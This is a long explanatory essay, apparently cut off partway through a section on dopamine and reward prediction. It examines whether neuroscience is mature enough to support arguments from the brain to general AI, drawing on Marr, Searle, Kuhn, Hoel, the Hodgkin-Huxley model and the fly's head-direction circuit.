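# How mature neuroscience is, and what that means for arguments from brains to general AI

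## The argument from brains to general AI

The argument from brains supports the claim that people can build general AI, an artificial system able to do most of the intellectual tasks that people can do. In its simplest form, the argument has two premises: brains produce general intelligence, and brains are physical objects that obey the same physics and chemistry as everything else. So some arrangement of matter produces general intelligence, and people could in principle arrange matter to do it again.

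People have made versions of this argument since at least the 1940s, and leaders in the AI industry still do. In the conversation *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind and has a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience, calls the human brain "the only existence proof that we know of so far" for general intelligence. An existence proof, in this loose sense, is a single case that shows something is possible without showing how to produce it.

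Hassabis also holds that the brain approximates a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited time and memory, and could in theory learn anything computable. The simple argument does not need this claim, which matters mainly in his dispute with the AI researcher Yann LeCun. LeCun denies that human intelligence is general at all, and The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS* reports that he cites how badly people play chess. Defining general AI only by the tasks people can do avoids most of this dispute.

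### Four claims under one name

People draw four conclusions from the existence of brains: that general AI is possible, that people could build it by some known method, that a given amount of computing would be enough for it, and that it will arrive by a given date. They often move from one conclusion to the next without saying so. Each requires more knowledge of brains to support than the one before.

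The claim that general AI is possible relies on almost no neuroscience. Anyone who makes it has to hold that the brain does the thinking and that the brain is physical, and people could defend both views before anyone had seen a neuron.

Arguing from brains that a particular method will work is harder, because any method reproduces some features of the brain and leaves out others. The argument requires knowing that the method keeps the features that matter. The method closest to the original is whole brain emulation, which would reproduce a particular brain's function by simulating its parts. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) requires an emulation to produce the brain's outputs through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of physical detail. A simulation, as the report uses the term, may get the outputs right by other means. The report's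 example is a language model that has learned from somebody's diary. The model could copy the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, it would most likely make one up.

The difficulty is choosing the level of detail. An emulation might or might not have to include, for example, hormones, ion concentrations and glial cells (the brain's cells other than neurons), and Zanichelli and colleagues treat the choice as an open empirical question. Hassabis expects foundation models, the large networks behind current AI systems, to form the backbone of general AI, but he leaves open whether enlarging them will be enough. His confidence comes from what those models already do, and he does not derive a method from his existence proof.

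To use brains to estimate how much computing general AI needs, one must also estimate how many relevant features a brain has, how often each is active, and how many arithmetical steps a computer would need for each event. Engineers count these steps in FLOP, or floating-point operations. For a single mouse neuron, Zanichelli and colleagues give 0.3 to 4 million FLOP per second, using models that treat the cell as a single point or as five connected compartments. Both models are crude by the standards of cell biology, and the estimates already vary more than tenfold.

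Predicting when general AI will arrive also requires forecasting how fast computing will get cheaper, how much people will spend on it, and how long researchers will take to find whatever is still missing. Any error in the computing estimate carries over into the predicted date.

This ordering applies only to arguments from brains. Forecasts that extrapolate the test scores of AI systems don't rely on neuroscience, so doubts about neuroscience don't affect them. Within the argument from brains, though, the claims need separate defences, because general AI can be possible without being near.

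### Neurons, synapses and how many there are

A neuron, or nerve cell, collects signals from other cells. When the combined signal is strong enough, the neuron sends a spike, an electrical pulse of about a millisecond, down a long fibre. The fibre ends at synapses, the junctions between neurons. At most synapses, the sending cell releases a chemical that makes the receiving cell either more or less likely to spike. Some synapses have a much stronger effect than others. Their strengths change with experience, and synapses also form and disappear. Neuroscientists call these changes plasticity, and most think plasticity is the main way brains learn. Brains also use neuromodulators, chemicals that alter how neurons respond, often many neurons at once. Researchers know of hundreds of these chemicals but have sensors for only a small fraction of them.

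A connectome is a map of the neurons in all or part of a nervous system and the synapses that connect them. To make one, researchers chemically preserve dead brain tissue, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph the slices under an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, complete maps exist for the roundworm *C. elegans* and the adult fruit fly. The largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. The largest human piece is about the same size, which is less than a millionth of the brain. These maps show which neurons connect, but they contain little about the molecules that determine how strongly a synapse acts or how easily a neuron spikes.

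The usual figure for the whole human brain is 86 billion neurons, close to 10¹¹. About 16 billion of them are in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer, according to *The uniqueness of the human brain*. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced the 86 billion figure to a 2009 study of only four men's brains and calculated that such a small sample can only place the average between 73 and 99 billion. Roberto Lent's group applied the same counting technique to the brains of five elderly women and found an average of about 67 billion. Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, still defends the usual figure. The disagreement hardly matters for the argument from brains, since all these averages are within a factor of two of 10¹¹.

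Nobody can count every synapse in a human brain, so researchers estimate the total. *On human nanoscale synaptome* multiplies the number of neurons by the average number of synapses per neuron, then halves the product because each synapse joins two neurons and would otherwise be counted twice. With 86 billion neurons and about 10,000 synapses on each, the total is about 4 × 10¹⁴. Common estimates range from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ because counting methods, people and brain regions differ.

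Totals like these are a poor guide to intelligence by themselves, so anyone who extrapolates from them has to know which neurons to count. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports that the brain of an African elephant had 257 billion neurons, three times the human average. But 251 billion of them were in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps to control movement, and only about 6 billion were in the rest of the brain.

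### Marr's three levels

A list of the brain's parts, such as neurons and synapses, is only one kind of explanation. David Marr, a neuroscientist at MIT who studied vision, argued in *Vision* (1982) that understanding an information-processing system requires explaining it at three levels. He illustrated this with a supermarket cash register.

The top level is the computational level, which describes what the device does and why that is the right thing to do. A cash register adds prices because addition fits what shoppers and shopkeepers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods should make no difference, paying for two piles separately should cost the same as paying for them together, and returning an item should cancel its price. In Marr's account, only addition satisfies these rules. Multiplication would break them, since a single free item would reduce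 the whole bill to zero.

The middle level covers how the device represents numbers and the algorithm, or step-by-step procedure, it uses to combine them. Most registers use decimal digits, start from the right and carry when a column exceeds nine. Roman numerals would require a different, clumsier procedure.

The bottom level is the physical machinery. A cash register may use wheels or transistors, and a child can follow the same procedure with a pencil. Marr also mentions a noughts-and-crosses machine that two programmers built from a wooden construction set. It ran the same unbeatable algorithm that programmers had written for ordinary computers.

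Marr thought that the levels constrain one another only loosely. Anatomy, synapses and spikes belong mainly to the physical level, and he advised extreme caution in inferring the brain's algorithms from them. He compared researchers who examine nothing but neurons to explain perception with someone who examines nothing but feathers to explain how birds fly. The shape of a feather makes sense only to a person who knows some aerodynamics.

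This looseness partly supports the argument from brains. If the same algorithm can run on wheels, transistors or paper, then brains being made of cells is not in itself a reason to think that computers cannot do what brains do. Marr rejected one popular objection, that brains work in parallel and computers one step at a time, because a programmer can rewrite any parallel program as a serial one. But the looseness also makes it harder to infer from the brain how to build general AI or how much computing it would need. Engineers might copy the brain's machinery, run its algorithms on other hardware, or take only the task from it. These approaches require different knowledge of brains and probably very different amounts of computing.

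### Strong AI, in two senses

The term "strong AI" can cause confusion here because it has two meanings. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) used it for the thesis that a computer with the right program literally has a mind. On this thesis, the computer understands things, and its program explains how people understand them. He contrasted it with weak AI, the view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind. Later writers, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil, have used "strong AI" for a machine with human-level abilities, which is roughly what general AI means.

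Searle objected that running a program is never enough for understanding. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rule book in English. The man receives Chinese symbols, matches them by shape and follows the rules to produce answers that nobody could tell from a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese. Philosophers have disputed Searle's conclusion ever since. Even if Searle is right, his argument gives no reason to think that a machine could not match human abilities, because it assumes that the room answers as well as a person would.

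Searle himself argued from brains that machines can obviously think, because people are such machines. He added that anyone who could exactly duplicate the causes of human thought could duplicate the effects. He considered it an empirical question whether a different chemistry could also produce thought, like the question of whether anything but chlorophyll could support photosynthesis. He denied only that something could think solely because it ran the right program.

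### The sceptic's complaint

Searle also found it odd for believers in strong AI to appeal to the workings of the brain. As he understood it, strong AI was attractive because it treated thinking as computation that many kinds of hardware could carry out, so researchers could explain the mind without doing neurophysiology. He thought nobody would bother with AI if it had to wait for an explanation of the brain.

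Sceptics question what anyone can extrapolate from brains when nobody can yet explain how they produce intelligence. In the interview *Noam Chomsky on Where Artificial Intelligence Went Wrong* (Katz, 2012), the linguist complained that early AI researchers had hoped for results that require a real understanding of systems people barely understood. He pointed to *C. elegans*, a worm with about 300 neurons. Scientists know its wiring diagram, he said, but still cannot predict what it will do. He called neuroscience "nowhere near as advanced as physics was a century ago"; other sceptics compare it to astronomy before Newton. Modellers have made some progress since 2012. Zanichelli and colleagues describe models of the worm, built on its wiring diagram and with a simulated body, that reproduce specific behaviours, but they also list inferring function from structure as an unsolved problem.

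More data may not fix this, because researchers can measure carefully and still miss the factor that matters. In Katz's interview, Chomsky gives the example of an experiment from about 1640. The experimenter dried and weighed a pile of earth, planted a willow branch in it and watered it. When the tree had grown, he dried and weighed the earth again, found the weight unchanged, and took this as proof that water turns into wood. The weighing was sound, but nobody at the time knew about photosynthesis or thought to ask what the tree took from the air.

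Chomsky suspects that something similar has happened in the study of memory. Randy Gallistel, a cognitive neuroscientist, argues that his colleagues have looked for memory in the strength of synapses when they should have looked for parts that store and retrieve information as a computer's memory does. Chomsky finds this plausible, but concedes that few neuroscientists accept it. If Gallistel is right, anyone who estimated the brain's computing power by counting synapses counted the wrong thing.

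Such a sceptic can accept that general AI is possible and still reject the rest of the argument. If the details of the brain matter to intelligence, people who do not know which details matter cannot tell whether their machine has them. If the details do not matter, counting neurons and synapses is a poor guide to how large the machine must be or when someone will build it.

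## What counts as a mature science

Sceptics who call neuroscience too young to support claims about AI seldom say what would make it mature. Its age in years is little help, because that depends on what counts as the start. Universities founded the first neuroscience departments only in the 1960s, but physicians were assigning mental faculties to parts of the brain in Roman times. Philosophers and scientists have proposed several other standards of maturity, including a shared paradigm, a unifying theory, success at prediction and control, and a record of solved problems. Neuroscience meets some of these standards better than others, so people who agree on the facts can still disagree about whether it is mature.

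### A shared paradigm

The word "pre-paradigmatic" goes back to Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he argued that a field matures when its members come to share a paradigm, by which he mainly meant a past achievement that researchers accept as a model of how to pose and solve problems, along with its theory and methods. Before a field has a paradigm, rival schools dispute its foundations and each writer starts from the beginning. Once it has one, researchers take the foundations for granted and work on detailed puzzles, which Kuhn called normal science. Serious anomalies, meaning results that conflict with what researchers expected from the paradigm, may bring on a crisis if nobody can resolve them. The crisis sometimes ends with a new paradigm replacing the old one.

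Neuroscientists share some foundations. Rotstein and Santamaria (2022), in *Development of theoretical frameworks in neuroscience*, define a paradigm as a general view made up of theories, classic experiments and trusted methods. Their examples from neuroscience include the ideas that the neuron is the basic unit of the nervous system and that changes at synapses underlie learning and memory. The first idea settled a dispute between schools. In the late nineteenth century, Santiago Ramón y Cajal held that nervous tissue consists of separate cells, while Camillo Golgi held that it forms one continuous network. Cajal's view won, and neuroscientists have built on it since.

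They agree much less about how to describe what the cells do together. Rotstein and Santamaria describe three frameworks. Some theorists treat a computation as a path that voltages or firing rates trace over time. Others treat neurons as noisy signallers and the brain as a system that uses statistical inference to estimate what is in the world. A third group borrows from engineering and machine learning, and divides the brain into modules or models it as a layered network. Rotstein and Santamaria think these approaches can complement one another, but they also report that theorists have no single definition of neural coding and have not agreed on whether they want an overarching theory. According to a review of *The Brain Abstracted*, its author, the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta, thinks new frameworks are likely to displace older ones instead of combining with them.

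In *Sciences of the brain*, Le Moal and Swendsen (2015) trace one dispute among neuroscientists to the nineteenth century, when Paul Broca located articulate speech in a region of the left hemisphere and Carl Wernicke argued that language depends on the connections between regions. They think neuroscientists are still divided between looking for where a function happens and looking for the connections that produce it.

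By Kuhn's standard, neuroscience has something like a paradigm for cells and synapses but not for cognition. But agreement among researchers is a weak test by itself. The phrenologists of the early nineteenth century, who assigned dozens of traits such as self-esteem and combativeness to places on the brain's surface, had a common doctrine, international journals and learned societies, but no experiments to support their claims. Kuhn asked for a real achievement as well as a consensus, and we need a standard other than agreement to recognise one.

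### Theory-poor but model-rich

Physicists organise their subject around a few fundamental theories, such as Newtonian mechanics, electromagnetism and thermodynamics. In *Scientific understanding across disciplines*, De Regt, Cornelissen and colleagues (2026) compare how researchers in nine fields come to understand what they study, and conclude that neuroscience has no such theories because the brain is too complex for one to cover. They use Gold and Roskies's (2008) description of neuroscience as theory-poor but model-rich.

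To see what the phrase means, it helps to have a definite distinction between theories and models. Levenstein, Alvarez and colleagues, in *On the Role of Theory and Modeling in Neuroscience* (2023), call a theory a set of ideas that people can use to explain a range of phenomena. A model puts some of those ideas into a definite form, often an equation, and applies them to a particular case. One theory, for example, is that a neuron's electrical properties arise from its membrane, which lets some substances through and holds others back. A simple model based on this theory is

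τ dV/dt = −V + V_rest

Here V is the voltage across the membrane, V_rest is its resting value, and τ is a constant that sets how fast the cell responds. After a disturbance ends, the gap between V and V_rest shrinks to about 37% of its size in each interval τ. An experimenter can check this on a real cell. But the equation covers only a passive membrane, without the channels that produce spikes, and it doesn't explain what the cell contributes to seeing or remembering.

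Neuroscientists have many models but do not derive them from a general theory of the brain. De Regt and colleagues describe how modellers often borrow mathematics developed for other purposes. One example is the small-world network, in which most connections are local but a few long-range links keep any two points only a few steps apart. Modellers have used it to explain how brains send signals efficiently and how they limit the wiring they need. But a network can have this property because neighbouring points form tight triangles with a few long-range links, because it consists of modules within modules, or because its long-range links follow a particular statistical distribution. A researcher who knows that a brain is a small-world network still has to work out, case by case, which of these holds and what difference it makes to the animal.

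De Regt and colleagues regard this variety of models as useful, since different models answer different questions. That seems right for much of neuroscience, but the variety is little help to someone who wants to extrapolate from the whole brain. A modeller with a good account of the material and energy one circuit's wiring uses, and another of one cell's voltage, can't combine them to deduce what the whole brain can do.

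### Whether physics is the right comparison

The psychologist Gary Marcus argued in "The Trouble With Brain Science" (*New York Times*, 2014) that nobody should expect neuroscience to look like physics, because living things are products of historical accident. Los Thunderlads' *The "two separate languages" of neuroscience and psychology* (2014) reproduces the passage. In his account, species solved their problems with whatever happened to be available, which sent them down one evolutionary path rather than another. His example is the cerebellum, which has vastly more neurons than the prefrontal cortex. He thinks no overarching theory of neuroscience could have predicted that. The African elephant is a more extreme case, with nearly all its neurons in the cerebellum.

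Examples from other sciences support his view. Chemistry rests on quantum mechanics, but de Regt and colleagues note that chemists can solve its equations exactly only for the tiniest molecules. For everything else they rely on approximations and rules of thumb. Some of these contradict one another, and chemists switch between them as the problem requires, yet hardly anybody calls chemistry immature. Biology is even less unified, and its most unifying theory, evolution, leads biologists to expect variety. Rotstein and Santamaria want neuroscientists to build on evolution for this reason. They suggest that animals of the same species may carry different strategies for solving the same problem, much as they carry different versions of a gene, so there may be no single best solution.

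Marcus gives a good reason to stop requiring elegance of a mature science, but not to stop requiring prediction. Chemists can use their patchwork of partial models to predict, from the structure of a molecule that nobody has made, roughly how it will react. Neuroscientists' partial models have to be similarly useful if their field is also to be excused from needing a unifying theory.

### Solving problems

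Levenstein and colleagues treat science as a way of solving empirical problems and theories as tools for solving them. They propose judging a theory by which problems it solves, how easily people can use it and how good its solutions are, a standard that makes no reference to physics. They divide problems into three kinds: what a phenomenon is, how it arises and why it exists.

Research on the primary visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to process signals from the eyes, has addressed all three, as Levenstein and colleagues describe in a 2020 preprint of the paper. Experimenters found that each cell responds most strongly to a small striped patch at a certain place in the visual field, with a certain tilt and stripe width. Modellers then explained how a cell could come to respond this way. Cells in the thalamus, which passes signals from the eyes to the cortex, respond to spots of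 light or dark, and a cortical cell that collects signals from a suitable row of them will respond to a stripe. Theorists asked why a brain would represent scenes in this way, and showed that such patches represent a scene accurately with few spikes.

"Why" explanations need some care, because a theorist can protect almost any of them by adding assumptions. The preprint gives an example from research on foraging rats, which lingered at feeding sites longer than they should have if they were maximising their reward. The researchers could still call the behaviour optimal by assuming that leaving had a hidden downside for the rat. That assumption alone would have been an excuse, but they went on to look for evidence of the downside in neural recordings and further behavioural tests, and found signs of something that worked like regret.

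By the problem-solving standard, neuroscience is a working science that has solved many problems and has even more left to solve. The standard's weakness is that the research community decides when a solution is adequate, and phrenologists would have judged their own solutions adequate. Levenstein and colleagues therefore add an outside check, comparing whole frameworks by how well they let people predict and control the world.

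Neuroscience has an uneven record on control. Le Moal and Swendsen cited an estimate in 2015 that more than 700,000 people had implanted or other devices for stimulating or recording from the nervous system, and electrical stimulation had become a common treatment for the tremor of Parkinson's disease. In psychiatry they found very little progress. Doctors had no blood test for depression. Researchers had found the first effective drugs by chance in the 1950s, and Le Moal and Swendsen saw no dramatically new ones since. Control can also come before explanation. Patients were benefiting from those drugs about ten years before the first reports on the brain chemicals through which they were supposed to work.

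### Hoel's argument from consciousness

Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist by training, thinks the field is failing at something more basic. In *Neuroscience is pre-paradigmatic. Consciousness is why*, published in his newsletter The Intrinsic Perspective, he argues that neuroscience is pre-paradigmatic because consciousness is the brain's primary function and neuroscientists have no well-accepted theory of it.

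Few people would dispute the second premise. Hoel defends the first by appealing to ordinary experience: people drink because they feel thirsty and talk because they feel sociable, and they perceive, remember and reason within a stream of consciousness. He finds the same view in William James, one of the founders of psychology. He also attacks the experiments that seemed to show that people do a lot without consciousness. In blindsight, patients with damage to the visual cortex respond correctly to things they say they cannot see. Hoel points out that the evidence came mainly from three patients, and that careful tests of the most-studied one found he had some degraded visual experience. In another experiment, viewers watching people pass a basketball failed to notice someone in a gorilla suit. Only 8% noticed in the hardest version of the original study, but 60% did in a recent attempt to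 repeat it.

These corrections matter, but they show only that people are conscious of more than some psychologists thought. They don't establish the premise that consciousness is the brain's primary function. Brains also regulate breathing and heartbeat, and cells in the hypothalamus keep body temperature steady without anyone having to feel anything. Even for decisions, where Hoel's case should be strongest, Le Moal and Swendsen conclude that people make most of their choices and judgements unconsciously. "Primary function" is also ambiguous. It might mean what natural selection favoured brains for, what most of their activity contributes to, or what matters most to their owners. Hoel's examples support the last reading best, but a science doesn't have to be organised around what its subjects value most. Levenstein and colleagues define neuroscience more broadly, by phenomena that concern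 neurons, the nervous system and its contribution to cognition and behaviour. On their definition, consciousness is one large unsolved problem among others.

Hoel says that a field is pre-paradigmatic when an anomaly has made its members insecure, and he quotes a passage in which Kuhn lists fields that were in difficulty before a new theory arrived. But nearly all the fields in that passage, including the study of motion before Galileo and physics before quantum mechanics, already had established theories that anomalies then undermined, which is how Kuhn describes a crisis. The only field that Kuhn calls pre-paradigm in the passage is the study of light before Newton, and he exempts it from what he says about long-standing anomalies. An anomaly also has to contradict an expectation, and neuroscientists have no accepted theory that leads them to expect unconscious brains. Hoel would do better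 to argue that the field lacks a shared framework for its central question. That would fit Kuhn's account well enough, but it depends on accepting that consciousness is the central question.

Some of Hoel's evidence doesn't depend on consciousness and is harder to dismiss. He cites a 2022 paper in *Nature* which found that reproducible studies linking brain-wide measurements to psychological traits need thousands of participants, while most studies had used dozens. He also describes a 2021 study of averaging, which researchers usually do over many trials because neural recordings are so noisy. If the average means something to the brain, single responses should resemble it closely enough for other brain areas to recognise, and an animal should perform better on trials where the resemblance is closer. Recordings from mice showed neither. The study had not passed peer review when Hoel wrote,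 so it should be treated more as a reason for caution than as an established finding.

Even if Hoel is right about everything, his conclusion bears on general AI only if consciousness is necessary for the abilities in question, because general AI is defined by what a system can do. Hoel comes close to claiming this for people when he describes the powers of cognition as serving consciousness. But even if people reason through conscious experience, a machine might solve the same problems another way. The lack of a theory of consciousness is a serious obstacle to answering Searle's question of whether a machine has a mind, but a smaller one to finding out whether a machine could do a person's intellectual work. For the second question, it matters mainly to those who plan to copy selected features of the brain, since they might leave out whatever consciousness contributes.

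### Prediction without an explanation

Some neuroscientists have responded to the brain's complexity by changing what they mean by understanding it. Jeff Lichtman of Harvard, who maps neural wiring, told Nautilus in 2020 that nobody will ever understand the brain, just as nobody ever fully understands New York City, because too much is going on at once to put into a sequence of words. He proposed describing the brain instead, and compared this to what the Hubble telescope does for astronomers. His interviewer, Grigori Guitchounts, who was then finishing a doctorate in neuroscience, objected that any description leaves something out, and that deciding what to leave out already requires some understanding of the subject.

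Lichtman has since set a more demanding goal. In *From Pixels to Minds*, Jain and Lichtman (2026) argue that evolution has filled nervous systems with so many ingenious tweaks and makeshift repairs that people will struggle to reduce them to simple, readable models. They propose to measure understanding of a neural circuit by three abilities. Researchers should be able to simulate the circuit's activity under many different conditions, given its wiring and the relevant physiology; predict the effects of silencing particular neurons, cutting connections or changing the strength of synapses; and generate artificial connectomes that are statistically, and perhaps functionally, indistinguishable from real ones.

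A major strength of these tests is that researchers can fail them. Predicting the effects of interventions is probably the most informative test, because a model can match ordinary activity by picking up correlations and then make wrong predictions when somebody changes the circuit. Generating connectomes reveals less about function, because a program might learn which kinds of neuron usually connect to which and produce convincing wiring without anyone learning what the wiring does. All three tests concern circuits, so a team could pass them for a piece of cortex and still be unable to say what task it performs, which an explanation at Marr's computational level requires. Jain leads the connectomics team at Google, and the pair expect AI to supply the models, so the proposal also suits the tools they are developing.

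Those models may be as hard to interpret as the circuits they imitate. In 2020 Lichtman said of a machine with the wiring of a human brain that "we wouldn't understand how it was working". Under the 2026 tests, people who built such a machine and could predict its behaviour might count as understanding it.

De Regt and colleagues give reasons to resist this. In their account, scientists understand a phenomenon when they can explain it with a theory that fits the evidence, is consistent and is intelligible to them. One sign that a theory is intelligible is that scientists can see its characteristic consequences without doing the exact calculation. For example, a chemist can foresee whether two molecules will bond by picturing how their electron clouds will overlap. For neuroscience, de Regt and colleagues adopt a version that applies to models as well as theories. A researcher who can only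 run a large network and read off its output does not meet this standard. They also think that astrophysicists whose simulation of a star runs correctly, and who know the physics that went into it, understand the star only if they can see how the assumptions led to the result.

However, a model that fails the test now may pass it later, because what scientists find intelligible depends on their skills and background, which change. De Regt and colleagues also offer the test as one sufficient sign of intelligibility among several possible ones, so a model that fails it may still be intelligible. Even an opaque model can help researchers towards an explanation, because they can silence its simulated neurons one at a time, as often as they like, which no experimenter can do with a living brain.

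An opaque model that predicts a brain circuit's behavior well is an achievement, but calling it understanding hides a difference that matters for AI. If the model correctly predicts the effects of interventions, its builders have captured something about how the circuit works without being able to say what. That could be enough to replace the circuit with a working copy, but an engineer deciding which of the brain's features to keep also needs the explanation.

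### Four criteria

The standards overlap, and four questions cover most of what is useful in them.

Measurement comes first because the other three depend on it. Researchers must be able to record the quantities that matter in enough cells and individuals, and get the same results when they repeat the work. Careful measurement doesn't guarantee an explanation, as the willow experiment showed.

The next criterion is local mechanism. A science meets it for a particular effect, such as a spike or a cell's selective response to stripes, when researchers can name the parts that produce the effect, explain how they interact, and say what would change if one part were different.

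A field meets the prediction criterion when its models correctly forecast results under conditions the modellers did not use to build them. Forecasting the effects of an intervention counts for more than forecasting the next stretch of undisturbed activity. An opaque model can meet this criterion without meeting the previous one.

Neuroscience would have a general theory if some set of principles connected its local explanations to the abilities of the whole brain. Given Marcus's argument, the theory need not be short or elegant, or predict how many neurons the cerebellum has. Researchers should be able to use it to work out which details of the brain its abilities depend on and which they could change without losing any of those abilities.

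## What neuroscience can measure, explain and predict

Neuroscience's most complete successes are at small scales. Researchers can calculate the speed of a nerve impulse from measurements on a patch of membrane, and they can identify the cells that track which way a fly is facing and explain how they do it. For larger pieces of brain, researchers have detailed maps and models that predict activity fairly well under some conditions, but they can explain much less about how those pieces work.

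### The spike

A passive membrane, the subject of the simple voltage equation in the previous section, cannot produce a spike. Hodgkin and Huxley (1952), in *A quantitative description of membrane current and its application to conduction*, worked out what else a nerve fibre needs. They used the giant axon of the squid, a fibre about half a millimetre across, which is wide enough to take an electrode along its inside. They held the membrane at one voltage after another, a technique called the voltage clamp, and measured the current that crossed it each time. Then they separated the current carried by sodium ions from the current carried by potassium ions, and wrote the total as

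I = C dV/dt + g_K n⁴ (V − V_K) + g_Na m³h (V − V_Na) + g_L (V − V_L)

Here I is the current through a square centimetre of membrane, and V is the difference between the membrane's voltage and its resting value. The first term is the current that charges the membrane, which stores charge like a capacitor with capacitance C. The faster the voltage changes, the larger this current is.

The second term is the potassium current. V_K is the voltage at which potassium ions have no net tendency to flow, so V − V_K measures the force driving them. Conductance is how easily ions can cross the membrane. The constant g_K is the maximum conductance for potassium, and n, which varies between 0 and 1, determines how much of it is available. The third term describes the sodium current in the same way, but with two variables. A rise in m turns the current on, and a fall in h turns it off. The last term is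 a small leak of chloride and other ions, with a fixed conductance.

The variable n changes according to

dn/dt = α(1 − n) − βn

where α and β are rates that depend only on the voltage at that moment. Similar equations govern m and h. One way to picture n⁴ is to suppose that potassium can cross only where four particles in the membrane are all in the right position, and that each is there with probability n. At rest n is about 0.32, so n⁴ is about 0.01 and the membrane has 1% of its maximum potassium conductance. If the experimenter shifts the voltage by 100 millivolts in the direction of a spike, n climbs to about 0.95 and the conductance to 82% of its maximum.

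A spike occurs because the three variables change at different speeds. A stimulus shifts the voltage and m rises first, so sodium flows in. That shifts the voltage further and raises m again. The other two variables change more slowly. The fall in h stops the sodium, while the rise in n lets potassium out, which brings the voltage back. For a few milliseconds afterwards, h is still low and n still high, so the fibre needs a stronger stimulus to spike again.

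Hodgkin and Huxley took every constant from the clamp experiments, in which they had fixed the voltage. They then let the voltage in the equations vary freely and calculated what a nerve should do. To find the speed of a travelling spike, they guessed a value, worked through the equation in small time steps, and adjusted the guess until the voltage returned to rest instead of growing towards infinity. The calculated speed was 18.8 metres per second, 11% below the 21.2 they measured in the same fibre. The equations also gave the shape of the spike, the recovery period after it, and a threshold of about 6 millivolts, compared with about 8 in the experiment. They reproduced anode break, in which a nerve spikes when a current that was holding it further from its threshold stops. One clear failure was that the calculated spike exchanged too much potassium, and they had no satisfactory explanation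 for it.

In Marr's terms, this is an explanation at the physical level, because it covers how a membrane produces a spike but not what the spike is for. Hodgkin and Huxley were cautious even at that level, writing that quite different equations could probably have done as well and that the success of theirs was no evidence for the particles they had imagined. According to the history *The crucial decade that ion channels were proven to exist*, their papers never mention ion channels, the protein pores through which the ions pass.

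Other researchers worked out the mechanism later. If charged particles move inside the membrane, their movement should produce a tiny current of its own. Experimenters first recorded such currents in 1973, according to *Fifty years of gating currents and channel gating*. In the 1980s, others determined the structure of the channels and found that each has four similar parts, each with a charged segment that acts as a voltage sensor. *The 70‐year search for the voltage‐sensing mechanism of ion channels* (Catacuzzeno and Franciolini, 2022) calls the match between these four parts and the fourth power in the equation a remarkable prediction. That seems generous, because Hodgkin and Huxley had noticed that a fifth or sixth power might fit better and kept the fourth for simplicity.

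The new recordings also contradicted the simple picture of particles that flip between two positions. Such particles would produce a current that starts at full strength, but the recorded current builds up first. Opening one channel moves 12 to 16 elementary charges, while the 1952 method gave minimums of 6 for sodium and 4.5 for potassium. The equations had predicted the spike well for decades before anyone knew this, so a model can accurately predict what a system does even if its description of the parts is incomplete or wrong.

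### A compass in the fly's brain

To walk or fly in a chosen direction, a fruit fly must track which way it is facing, even when it cannot see. It does this with a ring of cells called EPG neurons, or compass neurons. Their input branches divide up a doughnut-shaped structure called the ellipsoid body, so that neighbouring cells correspond to neighbouring directions. At any moment, the cells in one part of the ring are active, and this bump of activity moves around it as the fly turns.

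Theorists had proposed a network of this kind, called a ring attractor, decades earlier to explain direction-sensitive cells in mammals. Active cells in the ring excite one another and their neighbours, directly or through loops. Inhibitory cells suppress activity elsewhere, so the ring settles on a single bump, which persists without outside input. A second group, the PEN neurons, receives signals about the fly's own turning and pushes the bump one way or the other. Visual landmarks reach the ring through other cells and keep the bump aligned with the world. *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables* describes recordings in which the bump follows the fly's turns in darkness and stays in place when the fly stops.

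The theory also makes more specific predictions. *Ring Attractor Dynamics Emerge from a Spiking Model* (Kakaria and de Bivort, 2017) lists five signs of a ring attractor that earlier recordings from flies had shown. For example, when a fly sees two competing landmarks, the bump locks onto one and only occasionally switches to the other. Cells that simply mapped the visual scene should show two bumps.

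This circuit has an explanation at all three of Marr's levels. The task is to maintain an estimate of heading, the procedure is to keep one bump of activity and shift it by the amount of each turn, and the parts are identified cells with known connections. Researchers are also working out how the fly uses this estimate. *Neuronal calcium spikes enable vector inversion in the Drosophila brain* sets out a framework in which cells further along the pathway carry a wave of activity that represents an arrow. The position of the wave's peak gives the arrow's angle, and the peak's height gives its length. In this framework, shifting the wave by half a turn reverses the arrow.

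Other insects perform the same task with different wiring. Pisokas, Heinze and Webb (2020), in *The head direction circuit of two insect species*, modelled the circuits of the fruit fly and the locust and found that both can work as ring attractors. The fly's pattern of inhibition lets its circuit respond faster to a turn, while extra connections make the locust's circuit more tolerant of noise. In the bee, one group of cells feeds straight back to the compass neurons inside the ellipsoid body. According to *A multi-resolution imaging and analysis pipeline for comparative circuit reconstruction in insects* (2026), the fly lacks this direct link and closes the loop through its PEN neurons. These differences support Marr's claim that the levels only loosely constrain one another. A copy of every connection in the fly would include some that a compass does not need.

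Parts of the account are still unresolved. *Global inhibition in head-direction neural circuits* compares two classes of model that assign the essential inhibition to different cells. *Estimating orientation in natural scenes* (2024) notes that nobody had tested the earlier ring models on natural images. The evidence is weaker in mammals than in flies. Mammals' direction cells are spread over several regions, and researchers have not been able to trace the connections between them as they can in the fly, so they infer the ring from patterns of activity.

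### Dopamine and reward

Dopamine is one of the brain's neuromodulators, and neuroscientists have long had an unusually precise theory of what some dopamine neurons signal. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) set out the theory using recordings from monkeys. An unexpected drop of juice made the neurons fire a burst of spikes. Once a monkey had learned that a cue came before the juice, the cue triggered the burst and the juice itself had little effect. If the juice then didn't arrive, the neurons fired below their normal rate at the moment it was due.

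This pattern resembles a quantity from temporal-difference learning, a method that computer scientists had developed to train machines:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

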